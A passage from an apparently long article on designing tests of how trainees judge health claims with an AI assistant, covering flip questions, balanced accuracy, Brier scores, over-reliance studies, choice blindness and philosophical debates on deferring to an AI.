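Most problems in those experiments had an answer that people could work out or look up, and Rani and colleagues' participants had to call each news item real or fake. But the evidence for a health claim is often too weak to show whether the claim is true, as with the sports-drink claim when the only trial was in trained athletes. A trainee who has to call such a claim "true" or "false" can only guess, even if she has spotted exactly what is wrong with the trial.

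Leaving such claims out would make things worse. If every study in the test bears on its claim, a trainee can get full marks by repeating what each study found, without asking who took part.

### One claim with three right responses

Trattner lets people accept a claim, reject it or withhold judgement. In his October 2026 preprint, he pairs the sports-drink claim with three sets of evidence, so that each response is correct for one set.

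| Evidence | Right response |
|---|---|
| In a trial of adults who do not exercise regularly, the drink improved performance | Accept |
| In a trial of adults who do not exercise regularly, the drink made performance worse; in a trial of trained athletes, it improved performance | Reject |
| In a trial of trained athletes, the drink improved performance; there is no other trial | Withhold judgement |

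All three versions include a trial in which the drink helped, so a trainee who looks only for a favourable result will accept the claim every time and be right once. A trainee who notices that two trials conflict, but misses that only one involved the people in the claim, will probably withhold judgement when she should reject it. Every trial is randomised, measures performance directly and uses the dose and setting in the claim, so the answer depends only on who took part.

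Trattner has three more rules, each needing its own set of claims. An association doesn't prove a cause, a change in a proxy measure doesn't prove a change in the outcome that matters, and an effect may not hold at another dose, duration or setting. He also recommends borderline cases, such as a trial in office workers who rarely exercise. These participants are similar enough to the people in the claim for the trial to support it, so a trainee who has learned to object to any difference between the two groups will wrongly withhold judgement.

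The assessor should offer "I don't know" and "the evidence is insufficient" as separate options. "I don't know" means that the trainee can't tell what the evidence shows, but she can also be certain that it is insufficient. If the test combines the two options, a trainee can get the right answer simply because she didn't understand the evidence.

### Questions that a correct verdict does not answer

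Offering three responses doesn't help if the trainee can see the assistant's verdict, because she can copy "insufficient evidence" as easily as "supported". Trattner calls such a task *copyable*. In a *check-requiring* task, people can't answer correctly from the verdict alone, even when the verdict is right.

His example is a "flip question", which asks which change to the study would alter the right response. For the version with only the trial in athletes, the options are:

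- The researchers ran the trial in adults who do not exercise regularly.
- They ran it in younger trained athletes.
- It lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- They measured performance on a bicycle instead of in a running test.

The findings stay the same in each case, but the trial would support the claim only if the participants were adults who don't exercise regularly. A trainee who picks the younger athletes has at least thought about who took part. A trainee who picks the longer trial or the bicycle was probably applying another rule or guessing.

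Each flip question has four options, so a quarter of pure guesses will be right. If trainees answer 40% of these questions correctly, and those who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, only about 20% of all answers come from people who knew, since (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20.

Flip questions also have weaknesses. A chat assistant could answer one as easily as it gives a verdict, so the trainee has to check the evidence herself only if she can't ask the assistant. Seeing a correct verdict still helps a little, because a trainee who knows the evidence is insufficient only has to work out what is missing. The answer options also mention the participants, which may prompt her to use the rule. Flip questions therefore suit practice and tests that show the assistant's verdict, but not the main unassisted test.

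### Better judgement or more caution

Suppose a test has 100 claims, and the right response is to withhold judgement on 60, accept 20 and reject 20. A trainee who withholds judgement on everything scores 60%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of right responses for each of the three types of claim. She gets 100% on one type and 0% on the other two, so her balanced accuracy is 33%. Anyone else who gives the same response to every claim also has a balanced accuracy of 33%.

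Balanced accuracy can still rise when people have only become more cautious. In Trattner's model, each possible response r has a score U(r). The score is the person's general leaning towards that response plus, for the right response only, a pull that grows as she learns the rule. She chooses r with probability

P(r) = e^U(r) / [e^U(accept) + e^U(reject) + e^U(withhold)].

The table compares two ways a hypothetical trainee could change. She starts with a leaning of 1 towards accepting and no other leanings, and the right response has a pull of 1. In the first case, she loses her leaning towards accepting but learns nothing. In the second, she keeps the leaning, and the pull of the right response rises to 1.15.

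| | Right on claims to accept | Right on claims to reject | Right on claims to withhold on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 79% | 42% | 42% | 54% |
| More cautious | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Better at using the rule | 81% | 46% | 46% | 58% |

Both changes raise her balanced accuracy by about the same amount, but caution lowers her accuracy by 21 points on the claims she should accept. For each type of claim, the assessor should therefore report how often trainees accepted it, rejected it or withheld judgement.

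He should also test a rule that nobody practised. If practice taught trainees to ask who took part in a trial, they should improve on claims that depend on the participants but not on claims that depend on, say, a proxy measure. If they just became more cautious, their responses should shift by about the same amount on both kinds of claim.

Trattner simulated people who became more cautious without learning anything. On the practised rules, their accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points on claims that people should accept and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two types. The changes were almost the same on the unpractised rule (−9.4 and +4.5). Balanced accuracy fell by about half a point because the simulated people did not lean towards accepting claims on average, so the added caution had no such bias to correct.

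Real training can have this effect. Trattner cites an experiment by Lyons and colleagues (2024) in which a lesson on health news made American adults more sceptical of inaccurate stories about cancer, but also of accurate ones.

### Trattner's theory of learning from checks

Trattner designed these items to test his Verification Learning Theory. The theory covers practice where people judge claims with an AI's help and then read a correct explanation from another source. He proposes that people learn mainly from the checks they make themselves, and that they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. A flip question makes a check necessary, but if the task is copyable, people check more when they doubt the assistant. They may therefore learn less with an assistant that is always right than with one they know makes mistakes, a possibility Trattner calls the "accuracy paradox".

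The theory comes from a preprint and is untested. Trattner has only run simulations, using 1,000 sets of assumed values. Simulated people who only had to give a verdict checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right. They checked 40% when they had heard that it made errors at a certain rate, even though it made none, and 57% when it really did make errors at that rate.

Practising with flip questions typically raised balanced accuracy by 5.8 points in a test 90 days later, compared with practising verdicts alongside the always-right assistant. Scores after verdict practice were 3.6 points higher if the assistant made errors, and 2.4 points higher if people were only told that it made errors.

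These gains follow from the model's assumptions. In the model, reading an explanation without checking has at most 30% of the learning value of a check, so a group that checks more has to end up ahead. When Trattner raised that share to 90%, the gains shrank to 0.2 points or less.

Evidence on that assumption is mixed. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, people learned from an AI's explanations when the AI made no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than people who only found out whether they were right. But Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiments suggest that people can learn well just from reading a good example.

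The main rival theory is that doubt also makes people think harder about each check or read the explanation more closely. To compare the two, Trattner suggests telling some people that an accurate assistant makes errors. Both theories predict that this will help people who could copy its verdicts. With flip questions, his theory predicts no benefit and the rival predicts a small one. An experiment could easily miss that benefit, which in his simulations was only 0.5 points when doubt raised the value of each check by half and 1.4 points when doubt tripled it.

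### Rules that people still used a year later

There is evidence, from teaching without AI, that people can learn rules for judging health claims and keep using them. The Informed Health Choices project has taught such rules in East Africa. Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools either to give nine lessons or to continue as usual. The lessons covered 12 ideas, including that personal stories are an unreliable basis for judging a treatment and that small studies can mislead.

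A year later, children in the schools that gave the lessons got 68.7% of the test questions right, compared with 53.0% in the other schools. Guessing would have produced 39%. After adjustment, the gap was 16.7 points, down from 20.0 at the end of the lessons, because the other children had improved more. Only 62% of the taught children and 45% of the others took the later test, but even under the least favourable assumption about the missing children, the taught children were 6.4 points ahead.

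The results in secondary schools were similar. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, combined trials in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, half of which gave ten 40-minute lessons. A year later, 52.6% of students in the schools that gave the lessons passed a test by answering at least 9 of 18 questions correctly, compared with 28.7% in the other schools. The adjusted gap had narrowed from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points over that year, and 27% of the students had dropped out of the study.

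Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues (2025) describe the Rwandan trial in *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. Among students who had the lessons, 50.5% passed the test, compared with 19.5% of those who did not. The students without lessons averaged 34.7%, barely better than guessing, and their teachers averaged only 43.3%.

Adults who only listened retained less than the schoolchildren did. Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, had Ugandan parents hear either a podcast about judging treatment claims or ordinary health announcements. A year later, the podcast group scored 58.9% on average and the other group 52.6%. The podcast group's margin above guessing had shrunk by 29% since the first test. The researchers think more active practice would help. That is plausible, since the schoolchildren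 did exercises and classroom activities, but they also differed from the parents in age and time spent on the material.

The Ugandan primary school test happened to include an idea that the lessons left out, that a treatment can be associated with an outcome without causing it. Of the children who were given the lessons, 36.4% answered both questions on this idea correctly, compared with 27.3% of those who weren't. The adjusted gain was 11 percentage points, and the average gain on the 12 taught ideas was about 22. If the 11 points came from something general, such as caution or better reading, about half of the gain on the taught ideas could have the same source. But the lessons also taught children to ask what researchers had compared a treatment with, which could have helped them with the untaught idea.

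Some of the taught children's other answers suggest that they had learned more than caution. When asked about the last treatment claim they had heard, 27.6% of them said they weren't very sure of it because the reason behind it was not good, compared with 19.1% of the other children. The taught children were also less likely to say they didn't know how to decide (24.5% against 31.0%). So more of their doubt seemed to come from judging the evidence, by their own account.

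The health-information service could compare training with the assistant to lessons like these. If, after a year, trainees who practise with the assistant judge new claims no better than trainees who had ten short lessons, the service has little reason to rely on the assistant for training.

### Saying "I don't know" when an AI has an answer

People who can recognise weak evidence may still not say so when an AI offers them an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model chosen because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

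| Experiment | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answers appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

These figures are for people who had no money at stake. In experiments 2 to 4, other participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, people with the AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, still far below the 41% declined without the AI. In experiment 2, people with the AI and money at stake were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for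 those without the AI.

The participants may have been deferring reasonably to a source that happened to be bad. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results, because the AI was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know it was. Several more advanced models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so people used to such systems had some reason to trust this one. The researchers point out that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right.

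It is also unclear how far the results apply to weak evidence. Someone who can't remember the colour of a turtle has nothing to check the AI's answer against, whereas the trainee has the trial in front of her and can see that its participants were athletes. To find out whether an AI's answer stops her from withholding judgement, the assessor could give her claims with insufficient evidence, have the assistant wrongly call some of them "supported", and then compare her responses with those of trainees who see no verdict. As with other planted errors, some should go the other way, with the assistant calling well-supported claims "insufficient".

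### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A trainee who gives a wrong answer but knows she may be wrong will do less damage than one who is certain. The assessor can measure her confidence by asking, after each claim, how likely she thinks her response is to be right, from 0% to 100%. This also works when she withholds judgement, because she can be 95% sure that the evidence is insufficient.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

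Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is her stated probability and o is 1 if her response was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose she judges ten claims, gets six right and says 90% each time. Her score is

[6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24)/10 = 0.33,

which is worse than if she had said 50% throughout. If she had said 60% each time, she would have scored 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy.

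If someone says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time, her average confidence is accurate, but she can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. If she said 80% on the six answers she got right and 30% on the four she got wrong, her score would be 0.06. The assessor should therefore check both her score and how her confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment, people who had no AI and no money at stake had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right on 28% of questions. With the AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they were right on 10%. If we treat these ratings as probabilities and assume everyone always gave the average rating, the Brier scores would be about 0.20 without the AI and 0.52 with it.

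Asking people to rate their confidence may change how they answer. In that experiment, people without the AI declined to answer only 17% of questions, and the researchers suspect that the confidence ratings encouraged them to guess. The assessor could ask only a random half of the trainees for ratings and see whether the other half decline to answer more often.

### Strong evidence or a fluent argument

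An AI can argue well for a claim that has little support. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive wording affects people's decisions. They had 320 people predict whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One group saw only the prediction, and three others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

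The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy among the four groups, although they had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some people off.

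This experiment varied the style of the argument but not the strength of the evidence, so it can't show whether people relied on style instead of evidence. An assessor can vary both at random. Some trainees see the trial in athletes, and others see the trial in adults who don't exercise regularly. For each trial, the assistant argues that the drink works, either in plain sentences or in a fluent, assured style. Both versions have the same facts and length. The trainees then say how likely the claim is to be true.

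Suppose they start at 50%, and a favourable result in the right people is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, that result should raise their estimate to 80%. If a favourable result in athletes is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, it should leave their estimate at 50%. The table shows invented results.

| Trial | Plain argument | Fluent argument |
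|---|---|---|
| Trained athletes | 52% | 68% |
| Adults who do not exercise regularly | 78% | 82% |

With the plain argument, trainees' belief is 26 points higher for the better trial than for the trial in athletes, close to the 30 points it should be. With the fluent argument, the difference is only 14 points, mainly because trainees find the trial in athletes much more convincing than they should. An assessor who used only the better trial would have found that fluency added 4 points and might have thought it harmless.

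Trainees could reasonably be swayed by style if the assistant usually writes more confidently when it has better evidence. The assessor should therefore tell them beforehand that he chose the style at random. If fluent arguments still sway them, they are responding to something they know carries no information about the claim.

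## Testing whether disagreement rests on sound reasons

A trainee who rejects the assistant's verdict hasn't necessarily judged the evidence for herself. She may distrust all AI systems, cling to her first answer, or be lucky. Someone who rejects 30% of all advice at random will reject about 30% of the wrong advice, and an assessor who counts only the planted errors she rejects will credit her with catching them.

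The table uses the 100 claims from the two-stage test, where the assistant is right on 80 and the trainee is initially right on 70. It compares three ways she could respond to the assistant's verdicts.

| Response | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 30% at random | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 62% |
| Keeps every first answer | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 70% |
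| Keeps her first answer only if she finds a flaw in the assistant's | 10 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 84% |

Counting rejections of right verdicts identifies the random rejecter, who rejects right verdicts as often as wrong ones, but not the trainee who keeps every first answer. She rejects 70% of wrong verdicts and 30% of right ones, a gap of 40 percentage points, and she could do so without reading the verdicts. The trainee who looks for flaws has an only slightly larger gap, 42.5 points. To tell these two apart, the assessor has to examine their reasons for disagreeing with the verdicts.

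### General distrust

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people forecast real outcomes, such as business students' performance in their programme. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every experiment. But people who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

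A trainee who saw the assistant fail on Monday may reject a good verdict on Tuesday because of that failure. Minor disagreements can also lack sound reasons. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A reviewer who always adjusts the AI's answer a little may only want a say in the result.

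Warnings about AI can produce more disagreement without better judgement. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a general introduction. Students who read about ChatGPT's limits rejected 37% of its correct answers, compared with 19% in the other group. They also rejected more of its wrong answers, 51% compared with 44%, but this difference was not significant. If anything, they were worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

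Puppart and Aru doubt that general aversion explains this, because aversion should also have made students reject more wrong answers. But their study is too small to settle the question. The averages and spreads they report are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise, so the true fall could be as large as the 18-point change for correct answers.

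The same experiment suggests that people can reject a wrong answer without seeing what is wrong with it. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose among four others. They rejected 69 wrong answers but then chose the right one only 22 times, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. On two of the puzzles, 19 of 34 rejections led to the right answer, so some students probably saw what was wrong. On the other two, only 3 of 35 rejections did. Counting every rejection as a caught error would hide that difference.

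In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), Peters and Scharlau tested a simpler warning. People classified images with advice that got worse partway through, and some were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre behind the study. Other kinds of training may help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

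People can also be sceptical of AI and still fail to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked for their own mark.

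When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 for teachers who thought a colleague had given it. The researchers estimated the difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, though the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. These teachers were, on average, unwilling to let AI grade and doubtful that it was ethical, yet they corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. The study doesn't show whether the most sceptical teachers corrected more than the others.

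Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw the harsh AI as more competent. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions.

A teacher who gave the harshly marked work exactly 8 may have counted four correct answers out of five. But she may instead think that everyone marks too strictly and add three points to whatever mark she is shown, without checking the work. She would then also give 8 to the work that deserved 2.

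### What makes a reason sound

A reason for disagreeing is *sound* if it meets three conditions:

- It is true.
- It bears on the question.
- The person's verdict depends on it.

In the sports-drink example with the trial in trained athletes, the assistant answers "supported" and the trainee answers "insufficient evidence". If she says the trial had no placebo group, her reason is relevant but false. If she says the report has spelling mistakes, her reason may be true, but it hardly bears on whether the drink works. If she says the participants were all athletes, her reason is true and relevant. It is still not sound if she would have rejected the verdict anyway because she thinks all sports drinks are a fraud.

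The assessor can check the first two conditions by reading the trial. To check the third, he has to change something and see whether her verdict changes too.

### Five tests on one claim

In the first test, *locating the error*, the assessor asks the trainee to mark which of the eight sentences in the assistant's explanation contains the faulty reasoning. The correct answer is the sentence that moves from "the athletes improved" to "the drink works for adults who do not exercise regularly". If she guesses, she has a one in eight chance of being right. The assessor should also include explanations with no error and let her answer "none", because a suspicious person can find fault with any text if she knows it must contain an error.

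He then *repairs the defect*. In a new version of the report, the participants are adults who do not exercise regularly, and everything else is the same. The assistant again says "supported". A trainee who objected only to the athletes should now agree. This resembles Trattner's flip questions, except that the trainee doesn't see a list of possible changes that might give the answer away.

In a third version, he *changes something irrelevant*. The participants are athletes again, but he has corrected the spelling and moved the trial to another city. She should still disagree. If she now accepts the verdict, she was probably reacting to how careless the report looked.

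A trainee who sees all three versions in a row will notice what changed. The assessor should therefore assign the versions to trainees at random, or use many claims and show each trainee only one version of each claim. The table shows made-up results for two groups.

| Version | Group with sound reasons: verdicts rejected | Distrustful group: verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
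| Irrelevant change | 85% | 88% |
| Defect repaired | 25% | 80% |

The groups look identical on the original claims. In the first group, repairing the defect lowers rejections by 60 points more than an irrelevant change does, but in the second group it lowers them by only 8 points more.

Next, the trainee *predicts where the AI will fail*. The assessor gives her 20 new claims with their evidence, hides the assistant's verdicts and asks her to name the five it gets wrong. If she has noticed that the assistant overlooks who took part when this appears only in a table, she should pick the claims where that matters. Someone choosing at random would find four or more of the five errors only about once in 200 attempts.

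A good score here shows that she knows the assistant's weaknesses, which helps her decide what to check. A poor score is less informative, because she may have found a real mistake about the sports drink that the assistant rarely makes, and one mistake gives her no basis for predicting others.

Finally, she *faces pushback* from the assistant. In one version, it says it has reviewed the trial and stands by its verdict, but adds no evidence. In another, it cites a second randomised trial, in which adults who do not exercise regularly also performed better with the drink. She should keep her answer in the first case and change it in the second. A trainee who defers to the assistant will change her answer both times, and one who is attached to her answer will keep it both times. The assessor can add a third version in which the new trial is again in athletes, to see whether she changes her answer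 in response to anything that looks like evidence.

Someone who disagrees with an AI assistant may reasonably become a little less confident even when the assistant merely repeats its verdict. If the assistant rechecks its work and usually corrects the mistakes it made, its standing by a verdict is some evidence that the verdict is right. But if it is as likely to stand by a wrong verdict as a right one, its insistence is no evidence either way.

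A distrustful trainee can do well on many of these tests. She correctly rejects the verdict after an irrelevant change and resists empty pushback. But she fails when she should agree, after the repair or the new trial, so a set of tests in which the AI is always wrong would not reveal her distrust.

### Why explanations given afterwards are weak evidence

Asking the trainee why she disagreed would be much quicker, but people readily give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality and didn't mention its position.

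This doesn't prove that their explanations were invented. *Stranger than Fiction* points out that the position might have made one pair look brighter. A shopper who said she chose it for its brightness would then have given her real reason, and been wrong only about how bright the stockings were. Another shopper might have taken the question as a request to justify her choice, and never tried to work out what had caused it.

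Hall, Johansson and colleagues complain in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no research programme had continued this work, despite the article's fame. Their method, *choice blindness*, shows the mismatch in individuals. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

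People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% if we count those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few people gave their original reason, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling in the photograph they now held.

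Similar swaps work with opinions. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes experiments in which people who missed the change defended the opposite of a view they had stated minutes earlier. More recently, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* has challenged the idea that people are blind to the swaps, with evidence from pupil responses and behaviour that they detect some of them without saying so. If so, some participants may have been conforming to the experimenter, though that would not make their explanations any more reliable.

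People may remember why they rejected a medical claim better than why they chose a face, which is a matter of taste. But a trainee who learns that the assistant was wrong because of the athletes can easily come to believe that she had been concerned about them all along.

The assessor should therefore have her write down her reason before she learns whether she was right, and ideally before she sees the assistant's verdict. She might still have started with a hunch and found a reason for it later, but she can't fit the reason to the outcome. The assessor also knows which flaw in the trial to fix. If she wrote "all athletes", he changes the participants, and if she wrote "too few people", he enlarges the trial but keeps the athletes.

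The people who score the reasons should not know whether her verdict was right or which training she had. A scorer who knows that the participants were the problem and that she gave the right answer may mistake a vague remark such as "the sample seems off" for insight. Blind scoring prevents this, but it can't show that her verdict depended on the reason. Johansson and colleagues' raters were also blind, and they couldn't tell genuine explanations from those people gave for choices they hadn't made.

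### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

Suppose the trainee thinks she has found a flaw, but knows that the assistant is right more often than she is. Should she still disagree?

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them. She adapts an argument that Joseph Raz made about political authority. If people are more likely to reach the truth by adopting the authority's belief than by working it out themselves, then overruling the authority whenever their own reasons seem strong will tend to make them less accurate. On this view, the trainee should enter "supported" even though she thinks she sees a flaw.

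Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set her own reasons aside has no grounds left for resisting an authority who is badly wrong or abuses her trust. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose opinions a person weighs together with everything else she knows.

For yes-or-no claims, the assessor can measure which policy works better for a particular trainee. If she accepts every verdict, she is right on 80 of the 100 claims. The trainee who looks for flaws ends up right on 84. She disagrees with the assistant at first on 38 claims and thinks she has found a flaw on 16 of them. She is right on 10 of those 16, so she gains by keeping her answer. On the other 22 she finds no flaw, and the assistant is right on 18, so she gains by accepting its verdict.

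Suppose a colleague gives the same first answers and sees flaws more easily. She also finds a flaw in 10 claims where the assistant is wrong, but she mistakenly sees one in 18 where it is right. If she keeps her answer on all 28, her final accuracy is 72%, which is worse than if she had accepted everything. So Zagzebski's advice suits her, whereas Lackey's suits the first trainee. A reason that feels convincing is worth acting on if the person's convincing reasons have usually turned out right when she disagreed with this AI.

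A person may also know something that the AI doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the radiology study that Moehring described to Krass, found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average. If the trainee has read the table of participants and the assistant saw only the abstract, the assistant's general accuracy is a poor guide to which of them is right about this claim. But she may still combine its verdict with her own information badly, as those radiologists did.

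### Whether the disputed argument can count against the AI

The trainee might reason that the assistant is wrong because the trial's participants were athletes, and that she can therefore ignore the assistant's good record when judging this claim. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is legitimate. They mostly discuss *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging a question.

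David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two equally reliable friends who have often split restaurant bills in their heads. This time, one works out that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident. The first friend can't dismiss the second for getting the wrong answer, because that assumes her own calculation was right. She needs a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed calculation. She would have one if her friend were drunk or had announced a share larger than the whole bill.

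Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He says that after a disagreement, a person's confidence that she is right should match how likely she would have thought this before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Before reading any claims, the trainee could have expected to be right in 14 of 38 disagreements with the assistant, or 37%. When she has found a specific flaw, her record is 10 of 16, or 63%, so she can keep her answer, though her confidence should be nearer 63% than 100%. Her colleague, whose record is 10 of 28, should side with the assistant even though the colleague's objection feels just as strong.

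Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) argues that such views give too little weight to the evidence itself. If two people look at the same evidence and only one reasons correctly from it, what they should believe depends on what the evidence supports as well as on the fact that they disagree. The participants were athletes, and the assistant's verdict doesn't change what the trial can show. For Kelly, the trainee who understood this may be more justified in keeping her view than someone who misread the trial.

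Someone who has misread a trial feels just as sure of her reading as someone who has read it correctly. Kelly can accept this, because he is describing what the evidence supports, not how to recognise it. An assessor who has a reference answer can apply both standards. If the colleague who finds too many flaws happens to be right about the athletes, the assessor should credit her with a sound reason on this claim, but also tell her that she would be unwise to trust her objections over the assistant's answers in general.

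### Understanding, and questions of value

Even when deference gives the right answer, the person may not learn why it is right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who likes meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says it is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor might come to know this, but says she lacks *understanding*. Someone who understands why something is so can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ somewhat. An assessor can test these abilities, and the repaired and unrepaired versions of the trial come close to testing them.

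If the trainee enters the assistant's verdict because the assistant has the better record, the database may become more accurate, but she won't understand the evidence any better. She can also record her objection next to the verdict. A senior reviewer can then check the objection, and the trainee learns whether she had seen a real flaw.

Hills thinks understanding matters especially in ethics, because people need it to justify their actions to others and to act for the right reasons. Suppose a sleep supplement helps many people but damages the liver of one user in 50,000, and the service must decide whether to put a prominent warning on its page about the supplement. The assistant advises against the warning because it would frighten away more people than it would protect. The trainee disagrees because she thinks readers are entitled to weigh the risk themselves.

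There is no reference answer here, so nobody can count how often the trainee's objections to the assistant have been right. Zagzebski allows for moral authorities, but the trainee would need grounds for thinking the assistant is one, and its accuracy on drug trials isn't enough. Elga argues that people who disagree about a hard moral question usually disagree about many related ones too. A person then has no neutral record on which to count the other side as her peer, so Elga's view doesn't require her to give way. Christensen is more willing than Elga to accept that people should be less sure of their controversial opinions. For Kelly, whether the trainee should give way depends on how good her reasons are, and that is in dispute. Hills would have her get arguments from the assistant and judge them herself.

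Most of the tests still work in a modified form. The assessor can check the facts that both sides rely on, such as the one-in-50,000 figure. He can remove what the trainee objects to, by making the liver damage so mild and brief that no reader would care, and see whether she drops her demand for a warning. He can also change only the supplement's brand, which shouldn't affect her demand. He can have the assistant repeat its advice, then have it offer new evidence that readers misunderstand such warnings and stop taking medicines they need, and compare her responses. He can ask her to predict what the assistant will advise on other supplements, but he can't check her predictions of where it will be wrong, because there is no agreed list of its moral errors.

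If her answers follow her stated reason through all these changes, the assessor has good evidence that the view is her own. He still can't mark the view correct, because someone could apply a terrible principle just as consistently.

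## Assessing one person or group with the tests combined

An assessor has to consider the results of several tests together to judge how a particular person came to agree with an AI system. Suppose the health-information service gives the two-stage test to the trainee and three colleagues, Ana, Carla and Tom. The assistant is right on 80 of the 100 claims, and each of the four people ends up agreeing with it on 87.

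| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Final accuracy | Accuracy of first answers | Switches for the better | Switches for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 93% | 78% | 16 | 1 |
| Trainee | 74 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 81% | 70% | 18 | 7 |
| Carla | 70 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 73% | 60% | 22 | 9 |
| Tom | 74 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 81% | 81% | 0 | 0 |

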